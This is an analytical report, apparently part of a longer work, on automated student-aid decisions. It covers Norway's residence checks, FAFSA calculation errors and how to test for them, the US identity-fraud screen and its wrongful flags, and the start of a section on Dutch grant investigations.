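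Students have no reason to appeal when they are wrongly awarded money. In 2019 Lånekassen checked about 6,500 recipients of an extra grant for students whose disability prevents them from working alongside their studies. Just over 3,000 had registered income in at least one month of the period, though some may still have been entitled to the grant. When the fund later examined 1,255 recipients with income, 58% kept the grant, while 38% either couldn't show that their income was compatible with it or didn't reply, according to Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2025*.

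Override counts also miss errors, because reviewers can correct only the errors they notice in the cases sent to them. An override rate of 1% could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve almost everything. Reviewers can also override correct results. The share of FAFSA identity rejections that college staff override is therefore not the screen's error rate. Appeal and override counts are still useful as warnings, since a sudden cluster of appeals about the same rule probably points to a repeated fault.

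An institution's assessment of its own quality is no substitute for an audit. In its 2025 report, Lånekassen classes all of its roughly 1.11 million fully automated award decisions as correct and treats only 13,057 complex manual cases as at risk of error. These figures come from a risk assessment, which identifies where mistakes are likely, not from a blind sample. The chart containing them also shows 517,368 correct automated repayment decisions, although Lånekassen made only 429,093 repayment decisions in total. The previous year's chart shows the same number, so Lånekassen probably forgot to update it.

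The fund's 2018 review of refusals is a better example. The fund rechecked every 2017 application for study abroad that it had refused because the course was ineligible, and found no errors. Few agencies check refusals at all. But the fund didn't report how many applications it rechecked, so we can't use the rule of three to judge what the result implies for later years.

### Norway's residence checks

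Norwegian students who live away from their parents can have part of their loan converted into a grant when they pass their courses. Students report their own living arrangements, and Lånekassen, the student loan fund, later asks some of them for a tenancy agreement or other proof. Those who can't provide it lose the grant for that period, and the fund may bar them from further aid for a time.

According to the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in 2018 Lånekassen, Norway's student loan fund, used machine learning for the first time to choose which students to check. It checked 15,000 students selected by the model and a control group of 10,000 selected at random. The model's selection was "twice as effective" as the random one at finding students who had not documented their residence.

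The account gives only this ratio, not the hit rate for either group. The fund's report for 2018 says that it found as many discrepancies as the year before while checking nearly half as many students. The two are roughly consistent, since 15,000 checks at double the random hit rate and 10,000 at the random rate would find the same number of discrepancies as 40,000 random checks.

Without the hit rates, we can't tell how many honest students the model selected. If 3.5% of the random group failed the check, then about 7% of the model's group failed and 93% did not. If 20% of the random group failed, then about 40% of the model's group failed and 60% did not. The same strategy tells agencies to assess the risk and consequences of false positives before they use AI for control purposes, which they can't do from the ratio of the two hit rates alone.

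Lånekassen used machine learning again in 2019, for 25,000 checks. Its report for that year repeats the sentence about nearly halving the number of checks, which can't be right because the fund had also checked 25,000 students in 2018. The 2018 trial is therefore the only useful comparison.

The fund stopped the checks during the pandemic, when exceptions to the residence rules made them unnecessary. It resumed them in 2024 with a random selection of 24,342 students:

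| Result in 2024 | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Passed | 95% |
| Partly passed | 1.5% |
| Failed | 3.5% |

About 3% of all the students failed the check without sending any documents, and only around 0.5% responded and still failed. Some of those who didn't respond may have lived away from home and ignored the request, so the true share of wrong claims could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.5%, leaving aside partial passes and forged tenancy agreements. A random sample removes the bias in who gets checked, but the fund would have to follow up with the students who didn't respond to learn whether their claims were wrong.

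In 2025 the fund used fixed criteria to screen out students who were less likely to live with their parents, then randomly selected about 25,000 of the rest. About 3% failed the check, again mostly because they sent nothing. The check provides no evidence about the students who were screened out.

Lånekassen now uses machine learning to suggest who should receive a reminder to report their address correctly, but does not use AI to decide applications. The model learns from earlier residence checks, and its most important factors include the distance between the parents' home and the place of study. Since many students failed those checks by not replying, the model may partly predict who ignores letters. This does little harm when the model only suggests reminders, but it would be a serious flaw in a model that selected students for sanctions.

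With random checks, the fund has converted less grant-eligible money into ordinary loans than it did in the machine-learning years. In 2024 it concluded that a random check of this size probably doesn't reduce the risk enough, although a year later it acknowledged that the smaller sum might have other causes. It could measure the overall failure rate with far fewer random checks. At a rate of 3.5%, a sample of 2,500 would be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, leaving 22,500 checks for students who a model predicted were more likely to have given a wrong address. But more of the paperwork would then fall on honest students who fit the profile, such as those who rent a room near their parents' home.

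## Calculating student aid from rules and matched records

Federal student aid should be the easiest decision in student finance to automate, because the formula has a right answer for every applicant, Congress wrote the rules, and the tax authority holds most of the income figures. Yet in April 2024 the U.S. Department of Education estimated that known processing or data errors might affect about 30% of the forms for the coming academic year, according to Carrasco's *ED Releases Details on Reprocessing ISIRs, FAFSA Student Corrections*. Most of those errors came from a few software faults repeated across many files.

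### From the form to the grant

A student fills in the FAFSA and often has to invite a parent or spouse to complete part of it. Everyone involved must let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, send their tax data to the aid system, or the student gets no federal aid. For 2026–27, the data come from 2024 tax returns. If the transfer isn't possible, people enter the figures themselves.

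The software uses these figures to calculate the Student Aid Index. For a dependent student, the formula in Federal Student Aid's *Student Aid Index (SAI) and Pell Grant Eligibility* adds together:

- a share of the parents' resources, meaning their income after allowances for tax and living costs, plus 12% of their assets above a protected amount (the share rises from 22% to 47% as resources increase)
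- 50% of the student's own income after allowances
- 20% of the student's own assets

Savings of $5,000 in the student's name add $1,000 to the index. If the same savings are in the parents' names and above the protected amount, they add $600 to the parents' resources, which raises the index by only about $130 to $280.

Students whose family income is low enough get the maximum Pell Grant, whatever their assets. For married parents, the limit is 175% of the federal poverty guideline. Most other recipients get the maximum grant minus their Student Aid Index. Some students whose index is too high for that can still get a minimum grant if their family's income is below a second limit.

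Small mistakes matter most near thresholds like these. If the parents' combined income is under $60,000 and their tax return is simple, the formula ignores the family's assets. For a family with $100,000 in assets above the protected amount, a one-dollar rise in income from $59,999 to $60,000 adds $12,000 to their resources and roughly $2,600 to $5,600 to the index. The rules also keep changing, and each change requires new code that could be wrong. For 2026–27, Federal Student Aid's *2026–27 FAFSA Form and Pell Grant Eligibility Updates* (2025) lists new exemptions for family farms and small businesses, and a new cut-off that denies a Pell Grant to anyone whose index is at least twice the maximum award.

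The system sends the result to the colleges the student listed, which use it to prepare an aid offer. In 2024 the system mistakenly sorted each student's colleges by code number instead of keeping the student's own order, which some states use when they award grants. In its *2024-25 FAFSA Update* (2024), Federal Student Aid announced that it would reissue those records.

Matching people to records is another weak point. In the 2024–25 cycle, students with a parent who had no Social Security number had to enter the parent's name and address exactly as the parent had registered them. In testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Emrey-Arras (2024) gave the example of "Road" failing to match "Rd." The automatic transfer of tax data didn't work for these parents either, so they had to enter the figures by hand.

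### Verification and professional judgment

The federal system then selects some forms for verification. It may select a form at random, according to ISAC, the Illinois student aid agency. Students in the standard group confirm their income, taxes and family size. Others confirm only their identity, or their identity as well as those items. An aid officer at the college compares the documents with the form and corrects any differences. Federal Student Aid tells officers to stop verifying an item once acceptable documents have confirmed or corrected it, unless they have reason to doubt the documents.

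This human review covers very little of what could go wrong. Data that came straight from the IRS count as already verified, and the family can't see them on the form. Assets aren't on the list of items to verify. Officers check the figures that go into the formula but not the calculation.

If a parent amends a tax return after filing it, the IRS still sends the original figures, and the student's aid form doesn't show the college that the return was amended. A financial aid officer who knows about the amendment must correct the form, but officers don't have to ask whether a parent has amended a return.

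The tax data can also be accurate but out of date. If a parent lost a job in 2025, the family's 2024 income overstates what it can pay in 2026–27. An aid officer can use "professional judgment" to change the student's inputs, deciding case by case and recording the reasons. But if the system has selected the student for verification, the family must prove its 2024 income and the officer must finish the verification before making the change.

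Aid officers used to decide whether certain untaxed foreign earnings should count against a student's eligibility for the maximum Pell Grant. Since 2026–27, the system has counted them automatically.

### The 2024–25 launch

The 2024–25 form combined a new formula with a new processing system. The Department released it on 30 December 2023, three months late. At first the system could accept applications but couldn't calculate anyone's aid. *Department of Education*, GAO's 2024 testimony on the system's defects, found that the system had launched without 18 of 25 key requirements.

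The Department corrected one error before it reached any student's aid offer. It had not made the inflation adjustments to the formula's allowances that the law required. Federal Student Aid's *2024-25 FAFSA Student Aid Index Update and Timeline* (2024) valued the correction at about $1.8 billion in extra aid. The Department said it would send colleges their first records, with the updated allowances included, in the first half of March.

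On 22 March the Department admitted another fault in those records. It had miscalculated the index for dependent students with assets. Inside Higher Ed reported that this affected about 200,000 of the 1.5 million forms processed by then, or 13%. *Oops. Education Dept. discovers calculation error in over 200,000 students’ financial aid* (Binkley, 2024) attributed the mistake to a vendor. The software had counted the student's businesses and farms but left out savings and investments, according to a copy of the Department's notice that cintinative, a user of a parents' forum, posted the next day. A student with $5,000 in the bank would have received an index $1,000 too low.

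The Department may have known about this fault at least two weeks before it told colleges. According to GAO's testimony, by 6 March it had a list of 55 defects, seven of them critical and unresolved. One of the critical defects left families' assets out of the calculation, and this may have been the same fault.

Then aid officers noticed that some of the tax data did not match families' tax returns. Carrasco reported in *FSA Releases Details on Three Additional Issues With FAFSA Applicant Records* that the IRS had transferred the wrong education tax credits for about 15% of forms. This made the index too high on 5% of all forms and too low on 10%. Another fault, affecting fewer than 2% of forms, mixed income from amended returns with other figures from the originals.

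The Department first planned to reprocess only the records where a correction would increase the student's aid, which would have corrected wrongful refusals and left wrongful awards alone. This was defensible under the cost rule, but colleges objected strongly. They wanted accurate records, and some officers worried that a student who applied early would keep more aid than an identical student who applied late. Ferguson, in *In Reversal, ED Plans to Reprocess FAFSA Records Impacted by Recent Errors*, reported that the Department gave in within days and agreed to reprocess everything. Colleges could still use the original record if it gave the student more aid, so in practice the Department still tolerated many wrongful awards.

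It isn't clear exactly how many records the Department reprocessed. It had sent about 7 million forms by 9 April, and 30% of those is 2.1 million. It later left some flagged records alone after finding that they would not change, and it gave no total when it announced on 29 April that it had finished the work on tax data. Inside Higher Ed reported GAO's finding that the Department had failed to tell more than 500,000 students that corrections had changed their aid estimates, and some of them chose a college based on the wrong figure.

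Smaller faults continued for months. Federal Student Aid's *Update on Department Reprocessing of 2024-25 FAFSA Records* (2024) describes a wrong tax-credit value that caused the system to misidentify some single parents, who have a higher income limit for the maximum grant. The system also counted assets it should have ignored, which would make the index too high. Some records still had no index in November 2024.

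### Applications after the launch

By 25 August 2024, about 432,000 fewer people had applied for aid than a year earlier, a 3% drop. The number of high school seniors and other first-time applicants fell by about 9%. The gap had been 1.4 million in mid-May, and Education Week (2024) reported that it later narrowed to 2%. Emrey-Arras found the largest drops among independent students with incomes of $30,000 or less and dependent students from families earning $30,001 to $48,000.

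These figures compare one year with the year before, so they can't separate the effects of the different problems. Students had about 100 fewer days to apply. Technical faults locked some of them out of the form, and nearly three-quarters of calls to the help centre went unanswered in the first five months. The calculation errors probably explain little of the fall, since they happened only after a student had applied. They mainly affected students waiting for an offer. Many colleges ask students to commit by 1 May, and a school counsellor told GAO that some students had to commit before they knew what aid they would get.

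GAO's figures are good evidence that the launch reduced applications, especially from poorer students. GAO didn't measure enrolment, so the figures don't show how many people missed college as a result. It noted that lower-income students who don't complete a FAFSA are less likely to enrol, but those students may differ from others in many ways. The Department had expected overall enrolment to rise slightly that autumn.

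### The asset error of November 2025

In November 2025 Federal Student Aid announced another fault that left out assets. It could occur when one person typed in their income and another person's income came from the IRS. For example, if one parent types in $35,000 and the other imports $40,000, their total of $75,000 is over the $60,000 limit, so the family's savings should count. In some cases like this, the software ignored the savings. Federal Student Aid's *Reprocessing of 2024–25 FAFSA Records to Address Conflicting Information* (2024) shows that records mixing the two kinds of data had already caused trouble a year earlier.

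The fault affected about 20,000 applicants for 2025–26 and 2,700 for 2026–27. Federal Student Aid corrected the software on 9 November and reprocessed the 2026–27 records before colleges had paid any aid for that year. The index changed by 1,000 on average, and estimated Pell Grants changed for about 600 students. The average change in Pell eligibility was $80.

Federal Student Aid did not correct the 2025–26 records. It cited the small sums involved, the burden on colleges, and the fact that the error was its own. It estimated that correcting the index would have changed the Pell Grant for only 20% of the affected forms.

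We can roughly check whether the sums were small. If 20% of the 20,000 applicants, or 4,000 students, had the wrong grant by $80 each, the total would be $320,000. But the $80 might be an average over all 2,700 reprocessed records, including those with no change. The average change for the 600 affected students would then be $360, and the 2025–26 total would be about $1.4 million. Reprocessing all 20,000 records would cost colleges $400,000 if each took an aid officer half an hour, at an illustrative $40 an hour. The saving might not have covered the work, so the decision looks reasonable on cost.

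Leaving out assets can only lower a student's index or leave it unchanged, so most affected students lost nothing and some received too much aid. The Treasury paid for the extra Pell Grants. Other students may have received less aid, because colleges and states also use FAFSA data to divide grant budgets that are often fixed. The estimate of the financial impact covers only Pell Grants, so it excludes any such losses.

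The decision also treats similar students differently. A family that applied on 8 November could keep aid that an identical family applying on 10 November would not get. NASFAA's *ED Announces FAFSA Asset Calculation Issue and Resolution* (2025) warned that any later correction to the earlier applications, even one unrelated to assets, would trigger the new calculation and might reduce aid the college had already paid. If the records were left alone so that students wouldn't pay for the government's mistake, it is odd to make an exception for a student who corrects an unrelated answer.

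In effect, Federal Student Aid accepted a wrong index on about 0.1% of a year's forms, where the error favoured the student and correcting it meant reopening settled aid. It is much stricter about verification, where colleges must submit a correction for even a $25 mistake in a family's figures. This difference is partly reasonable, since the officer verifying a file already has it open and can correct it with little extra work. But the case for leaving the index errors uncorrected would be much weaker if they had underpaid 20,000 students, because people who needed the money would then go without it to save colleges some work.

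### Why checking files misses a repeated fault

The Department processes nearly 18 million forms a year, so the asset error affected about one form in 900. A random sample of 300 forms would have only a 28% chance of including an affected one. An officer who opened an affected form would see correct income, correct savings and a plausible index, and would have to work through the whole formula by hand to find the mistake.

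Aid officers found the tax-credit fault in 2024. It affected about 15% of forms, and the officers had families' tax returns to compare with the transferred data. People can catch a repeated fault when it is common and they have independent evidence of the right answer, but neither condition held for the 2025 error.

Trials with real applicants aren't enough either. Before launching the 2025–26 form, the Department ran four rounds of beta testing with members of the public. *Department of Education*, GAO's 2025 audit of the system, reports that the tests identified about 30 defects, most of which stopped people from completing the form. Testers submitted 122,340 applications. If the asset error was already present and equally common among them, it affected about 136. But those applicants would have finished the form without difficulty and had no reason to doubt the result.

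Test cases are better suited to finding wrong numbers. The tester enters an invented family, works out the correct index separately, and compares it with the system's result. It's often enough to compare two families that differ in one respect:

| Change between the two families | Correct result | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| The student has $5,000 more in savings, and assets count | The index rises by $1,000 | The March 2024 asset error |
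| One parent types in the same income that the IRS would have sent | The index stays the same | The 2025 asset error |

The second test needs to cover families on both sides of $60,000, because the fault appeared only around or above that limit. Neither test requires real applicants, and the software can rerun both automatically after every change.

The Department wrote test cases for 2024–25, but its records don't show whether it used them properly. GAO examined 244, of which 241 stated an expected result. For 186 of them, nobody had recorded the actual result, so GAO couldn't tell whether the system had passed or whether anyone had run the test. None of the 244 could be traced to the requirement it was supposed to test. For 2025–26, 59 of 108 cases had no recorded result. The earlier testimony also reported that, in the first cycle, Federal Student Aid had let acceptance testing begin with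 26 of 48 readiness indicators incomplete.

An agency can also run the same applications through two systems and investigate every difference. Normally one is the old system, but that would have been less useful in 2024 because the law had changed the formula and many results were supposed to differ. A second team could instead have written a simple calculator from the published worksheets and run real applications through both it and the new system. This would catch a coding mistake made by one team, but not a misreading of the law that both teams shared.

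Once the system is running, the agency can set alerts for unusual totals. A sudden fall in the share of dependent students with a contribution from assets should have raised suspicion in March 2024, when 13% of processed forms were wrong. The 2025 error was too rare to show up in a national total. To find it, someone would have had to examine forms that mixed typed and imported income separately, and ask why so few of those near the limit had any assets counted.

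Federal Student Aid's *Launch of Real-Time FAFSA Results* announced that since 31 May 2026 most students have received their index as soon as they submit the form, instead of one to three days later. This helps students, who can correct a mistake and see the result in one sitting. But a new fault can now reach thousands of them before anyone has looked at the day's figures, so alarms need to work faster.

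GAO recommended in 2024 that the Department adapt its testing guidance to a system it releases in stages and set standards for independent checks of the software. Federal Student Aid replied in April 2025 that it had a detailed testing plan and had hired engineers who could review the code. As of June 2026, GAO had not received the plan, and both recommendations remained open.

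## Screening aid applications for identity fraud

Faster FAFSA processing also helps people who apply in someone else's name. The income and assets they report can pass every check in the formula because the form describes a real person. Since 26 April 2026, the U.S. Department of Education has therefore screened each new application for signs of identity fraud. It rejects the riskiest applications before a college can pay any aid.

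### Ghost students

A "ghost student" enrols at a college, usually under a stolen identity, to collect financial aid without intending to study. The college takes its fees out of the aid and pays the rest to the student for living costs. At a cheap community college, that refund can be most of the grant. Online courses make the fraud easier because nobody has to turn up in person. If the fraudster also takes out a federal loan, the person whose identity was stolen is left with the debt.

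In NASFAA's *OTC Inside the Beltway*, a podcast recorded shortly before the launch, Aaron Lemon-Strauss, who runs the FAFSA programme, explained that stolen identities are hard to spot because they belong to real people. The Social Security Administration already confirms that everyone named on a new student aid account exists and is alive, but it can't tell whether that person is the one opening the account. Fraudsters sometimes reuse information, which can expose them. The Education Department inspector general's *Fraud Advisory* (2026) warns about parents' details that appear on several students' forms.

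Ghost students have been stealing aid for at least a decade, according to *What Is FAFSA Fraud* (Alonso, 2026). Lemon-Strauss put the cost to federal taxpayers at $1 billion a year and thought states and colleges probably lost even more. $1 billion is about 2.5% of what the Pell programme spent in 2025, though some of the fraud involves loans. The Department also says it prevented $1 billion of theft in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool*, 2026). That figure has to be an estimate, since nobody knows how much of the blocked aid colleges would have paid out.

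The Treasury's financial crimes unit found $270 million in suspicious activity linked to student aid fraud and referred the findings to federal investigators, according to *Treasury identifies $270 million in suspicious activity* (Mack, 2026). Suspicious activity is not proven fraud, and the unit sees only some of the payments, so this figure neither confirms nor refutes the Department's. The problem is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

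### The four risk levels

The Department built the screen with a financial services firm that it had not yet named when NAICU's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from an association of private colleges, described the plan. A machine-learning model assesses the application as the student fills it in. The Department keeps the warning signs secret so that fraudsters can't avoid them. At the end of the student's part of the form, the software assigns one of four risk levels:

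| Risk level | What happens to the applicant | What the college receives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | An ordinary record |
| Moderate | Nothing at this stage | A record with a note that something raised concern |
| High | A live camera check with government identification | An ordinary record if the applicant passes, a rejected one if not |
| Highest | Rejection, with no camera check | A rejected record with its own code |

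The college doesn't have to act on the moderate-risk note, but Federal Student Aid encourages it to check the student's identity. A rejected student can't receive federal aid until a college resolves the rejection. In Michigan, the student can't receive state aid either.

For the camera check, the applicant holds up a document such as a passport or driver's licence and takes a live picture. School identity cards aren't accepted. Software gives the result immediately. The check works only on a phone or tablet, though the applicant can borrow one. The applicant has a short time to fetch a document from nearby but can't pause the session and come back later. An honest 17-year-old who doesn't drive and has left a passport at home will therefore have the form rejected.

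Prisoners face the same check, even though many have no access to a phone. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), a set of answers to colleges' questions, explains that prisoners can submit the form, receive a rejection and then work with their college to resolve the rejection. Parents don't have to confirm their identity.

If the screening system breaks down, applicants go through unscreened and the college gets a note. The Department in effect chooses to risk some wrongful awards during an outage rather than block everyone, which seems right if outages are short.

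The Department also screened the 2026–27 forms that students had submitted before the launch, and selected about 300,000 of them for checks by colleges. That was at least one form in 60, since the Department processes nearly 18 million in a whole year. These students had already finished the form, so they couldn't take the camera check. Because of a limitation in the federal computer system, they were all placed in the verification group that covers finances as well as identity, so some may have to document items such as family size even if only their identity was in doubt.

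### Why the highest-risk applicants get no camera check

Lemon-Strauss's explanation is that the Department is so confident these applications are fraudulent that it would conclude any applicant who passed the check had found a way to beat it.

It can be sound to keep suspecting high-risk applicants who have passed a camera check. Suppose that 995 of the 1,000 highest-risk applicants are fraudsters. The check passes 95% of genuine people, and 5% of the fraudsters have forgeries good enough to fool it. About 50 fraudsters and five genuine students would pass, so more than nine in ten of those who passed would still be fraudsters.

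But the argument depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 are fraudsters. If 900 were, about 45 of them would pass, along with 95 genuine students, so most of those who passed would be honest. Refusing to offer the check would then deny those 95 students their quickest way to clear themselves. To know which example is closer to the truth, we would need the model's precision for this group, which the Department does not appear to have published.

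It is also odd that a highest-risk student who passes the camera check can still be cleared only by an aid office. Lemon-Strauss said that the camera check is generally better than anything an aid office can do. Karen McCarthy of NASFAA raised a version of this point with him, predicting that some colleges would complain that the Department had passed the job to them.

Perhaps the best answer is that a college can have evidence a phone camera can't supply. A student who has sat in a classroom for a month, or whose school counsellor can vouch for them, is very unlikely to belong to an overseas fraud ring. But colleges may also confirm identity by video call, where their advantage is much smaller.

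### Overriding a rejection

A rejected student receives a message to contact a college's aid office. An officer there confirms the student's identity, in person or by video, and records the result in the federal system. The system then calculates the student's aid eligibility and sends a new record to every college and state agency on the form. Other colleges can accept the result or run their own check, and could reverse the first college's override. If a college tries and fails to confirm the student's identity, the form gets a further rejection code, according to Oracle's *Support of ED April ISIR Comment Code Updates for 2026-27*, a release note for college software.

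This is full human review, but it wasn't available for the first week after the launch because colleges couldn't enter overrides until 3 May.

The student has to start the process, because colleges don't have to contact rejected applicants and Federal Student Aid expects them to leave most rejections alone. Lemon-Strauss said he would not contact them himself, because the person who replied would probably be in a scam centre overseas. If nearly all rejected applicants are fraudsters, writing to them all would waste a lot of officers' time and invite more deception.

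However, he also advised officers to be somewhat suspicious of rejected applicants who contact them. For the highest-risk group, he compared such an email to one offering a long-lost inheritance. Melanie Storey, also of NASFAA, pointed out that genuine students will also make contact, because they have no other way to receive their aid. Lemon-Strauss admitted he had no complete answer and left it to officers' judgement.

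The wording of the message makes this worse. Students in the high-risk group are told that the Department "couldn't complete the process" of checking their identity, while those in the highest-risk group are told, "We have detected fraudulent activity on your FAFSA form." No person has looked at the case yet, and the claim rests on a statistical pattern. Some genuine students will probably take it as final. The Department could instead say that it was unable to confirm the student's identity and list the documents to take to the college, which would give fraudsters very little help.

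Federal Student Aid also compares colleges' override rates. Lemon-Strauss told NASFAA that a high rate might mean the model had misjudged a group of the college's students, in which case the Department would update the model and rerun it. It might also mean that the college was letting fraudsters through. Both are good reasons to compare rates, but the comparison also gives an officer with a doubtful case a reason to refuse the override, because only overrides attract attention.

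### Rejections and wrongful flags

Under Secretary of Education Nicholas Kent said at a fraud summit that by early July 2026 the screen had rejected over 53,000 applications and saved more than $212 million. Carrasco reports in *ED Hosts Summit Focused on Combatting Fraud in Student Aid Programs* that Kent described all 53,000 as fraudulent. The saving works out at about $4,000 per rejected application.

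If the Department's savings figure counts the aid that every rejected applicant would have received, wrongful refusals increase it. For example, if 5% of the rejected applicants were genuine, the Department would have turned away 2,650 students, and $10.6 million of its savings would be aid they were entitled to.

Neither Kent's figures nor the Department's guidance to colleges includes a wrongful-flag rate. Lemon-Strauss told the summit that his agency was "comfortable" with the rate of overrides and had seen no college exceed what it expected, but he didn't give the rate. Even an exact override rate would give only a rough minimum for wrongful rejections, because some genuine students never ask for help.

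Before the launch, Lemon-Strauss predicted that if a couple of hundred people filled in the form together in a gym, most likely none of them would have to confirm their identity. For a group of 200, that is true if each person's chance is below about 0.35%, which suggests a very loose upper limit of roughly 60,000 people across nearly 18 million forms a year. Many of them would pass the camera check and lose only a few minutes. Still, officials could truthfully call wrongful flags rare whether they affected a few hundred students or tens of thousands.

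The Department should have better evidence than this. In a 2025 pilot, it flagged a couple of hundred thousand applications for colleges to check, without rejecting any. Colleges reported the results, which the Department used to develop the model, so it should know what share of flagged applicants proved their identity. The rest would be harder to classify, because a student who has chosen another college may ignore a request for proof just as a fraudster would. If the Department counted everyone who didn't prove their identity as a fraudster, its model may have the same weakness as one trained on Norway's residence checks.

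Lemon-Strauss said the Department will keep selecting a very small number of students for ordinary verification as a statistical baseline. If it chooses them at random, the results will help it estimate how much fraud the screen misses. To estimate wrongful rejections, it would need to draw a random sample of rejected applications and try to contact the people named on them. It could write to the address on each person's tax records, instead of the one on the form, and ask whether they had applied. A few hundred cases would be enough for a rough estimate.

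In August 2026 the Department reprocessed some applications because of a problem with the fraud screen (NASFAA, *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue*). A further round of reprocessing related to the screen followed (NASFAA, *ED Announces ISIR Reprocessing Related to FAFSA Fraud Detection Process*). Reprocessing also helps students who never asked for an override, but it can't restore a course place that a student gave up while waiting.

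### Refusing flagged students and repaying stolen aid

In April, Lemon-Strauss told colleges that they didn't have to check a student's identity if they had decided not to pay the student because they believed the application was fraudulent. A cautious college could have taken that as permission to turn away every flagged applicant.

The answers that Federal Student Aid published in July 2026 bar colleges from having a policy of refusing aid to enrolled or admitted students because of a moderate, high or highest risk level. If a flagged student asks for help, the college must offer to confirm their identity in person or by video. If the student's identity is confirmed, the college must continue to process the aid. NASFAA's *ED Publishes FAQ Detailing Two Distinct Identity Confirmation Processes* covers further guidance that the Department has issued since then.

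The July rule does not cover people whom the college has neither enrolled nor admitted. The college does not have to check their identity, and under the guidance it can make admission decisions "accordingly". Many students file the FAFSA before they have an offer. A college could apparently reject such an applicant because of the flag without having to find out whether the flag was right, so a mistake in an aid check could also lose the student a place.

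The same guidance confirms that colleges must repay federal aid that they paid to someone who wasn't eligible, even if the federal screen raised no concern and the college had no other warning. The Department reasons that colleges certify each student's eligibility and so bear the primary responsibility for paying the right people. The rule gives colleges a good reason to look for fraud, but they usually repay nothing if they delay a genuine student's grant.

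Suppose 100 students at a college carry the moderate-risk note, and five of them are fraudsters. If the college pays everyone $5,000, it will have to repay $25,000. If it holds all the aid until an officer has checked each identity, at $40 a student, it spends $4,000 and catches all five. The hold saves the college $21,000.

Whether the hold does more good than harm depends on how long it lasts. A two-day wait might cause each of the 95 genuine students $20 worth of trouble, or $1,900 in total. A six-week wait that forces them to borrow for rent might cost $500 each, or $47,500, which is more than twice the $21,000 the college saves. The break-even point is about $220 per student. The college saves the same amount however long the students wait, so the repayment rule gives it no reason to shorten the hold.

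Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) tells colleges to "use account holds aggressively when risk indicators appear", and suggests automatic holds for signs such as unusual address changes. At Macomb Community College, one of its examples, a hold can block registration as well as aid. The University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo of the student, a notarised form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card, in addition to photo identification. Students who have been homeless are more likely than most to have changed address often and less likely to have these documents.

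The document recommends lighter checks for lower-risk cases. It also tells colleges to set timelines for resolving holds, but doesn't suggest a maximum. A limit of, say, five working days after the student supplies acceptable identification would remove much of the harm while letting through little extra fraud.

Some of the other practices it lists burden honest students less. The College of Eastern Idaho, for example, confirms attendance during the first ten days before it releases some aid. Attendance is evidence about the individual, and a genuine student provides it by turning up. This check is less useful online, where a fraudster can have a chatbot write the coursework.

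The Department could also bear the loss when a college pays a fraudulent applicant whom the federal screen rated as low risk. Colleges can't see the signals behind the rating, so they have little chance of doing better than the screen. This change would give colleges less reason to watch for fraud, but the Department could still require repayment from those that ignored obvious warnings.

### California's community colleges

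California's community colleges had to deal with ghost students before the federal screen existed. The colleges admit almost anyone and charge no application fee, so a fraudster can submit thousands of applications cheaply. They therefore screen admission applications for fraud before considering aid.

The Associated Press obtained the colleges' fraud reports for 2024 through a public-records request. It counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. On those figures, the colleges stopped about 81% of the fraudulent applications before enrolment. The true rate is lower if some fraud was never detected, because the colleges could report only what they eventually found.

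The same reports recorded at least $11.1 million in stolen aid that the colleges couldn't recover. That is only about $50 per suspected fake enrolment, so the colleges seem to have caught most of the fake students before paying them, or to have recovered the money. Fake students could still take up places in classes.

These counts don't include genuine applicants whom the colleges wrongly flagged. If only 1% of the 1.2 million flagged applications were genuine, 12,000 people would have met a barrier to enrolling. A wrongful flag in California can also do a different kind of harm from one on the FAFSA, because it can keep a student out of class entirely, even if the student wants no aid.

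### The case for strict screening

One argument for strict screening is that it protects people whose identities fraudsters would use. The Associated Press described a Louisiana woman who had never been to college and discovered loans in her name, including one for more than $5,000, after her credit score dropped. She spent about two years getting the debt removed. Victims like her did not apply for aid, so they had no reason to watch for a decision and no aid officer to ask for help.

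Ghost students who fill a class can also keep real students out of a course they need to graduate, and the lecturer may find that hardly anyone on the register exists. Kent told the summit that each dollar lost to fraud is taken from a student. Pell Grants are an entitlement, so this isn't literally true of them, but the programme is short of money, and Lemon-Strauss worries that fraud on this scale could eventually threaten its survival.

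The previous safeguards were weak. The U.S. Department of Education's *Victories for American Taxpayers* says the Biden administration required identity checks for fewer than 1% of applicants, though Americans have to show identification to board a flight. The press release is partisan, but the comparison with air travel is reasonable. Lemon-Strauss also argued that an ordinary aid officer stands little chance against organised international groups that use AI. A central screen can compare applications from across the country, while an officer sees only those sent to one college.

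Better screening may even reduce the number of honest students who face checks. The older method sent large batches of people to colleges to prove their identity, and the Department now hopes to reduce such referrals to almost zero. If the new screen replaces hundreds of thousands of document requests with far fewer camera checks, honest students could be better off overall, even if a few have a worse time than before.

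Harm to victims also lowers the 80% threshold in the cost rule's starting example. If the debt and months of phone calls add $5,000 to the cost of each wrongful award, the threshold falls to 67%.

This makes a strong case for screening everyone and for the camera check, which takes most genuine applicants only a few minutes. It also justifies withholding money while a serious doubt remains. The case is weaker for rejecting people without a camera check and then waiting for them to complain. The form could let students start a college identity check while their aid stays on hold, so fraudsters would not receive money any sooner.

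### Bills in Congress

The Department launched the screen without a new law. The No Aid for Ghost Students Act, sponsored by Utah Republican Burgess Owens, would require the Department to screen every FAFSA for identity fraud. Alonso describes the bill as essentially codifying what the Department already does. The House of Representatives passed it 249 to 172 on 10 June 2026 and sent it to a Senate committee, according to GradPilot's applicant guide *FAFSA Identity Verification 2026*.

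In March, the House education committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 3 and also approved two other bills on aid fraud, ScamWatchHQ reported. One of those, the Student Aid Fraud Oversight and Accountability Act, concerns which colleges the Department should review first. The screen can continue whether or not these bills pass, but without a statute a later administration could drop or change it as freely as this one introduced it.

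## Selecting students for home visits in the Dutch grant system

The fraud screen for US aid applications uses a machine-learning model with secret warning signs. DUO, the Dutch government agency that pays student grants and loans, used a much simpler program to choose which students to investigate. The program scored students on a few facts, and its main criteria had been public since 2012. The Dutch government has nevertheless apologised for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. It is repaying fines and reclaimed grants to about 10,000 people.

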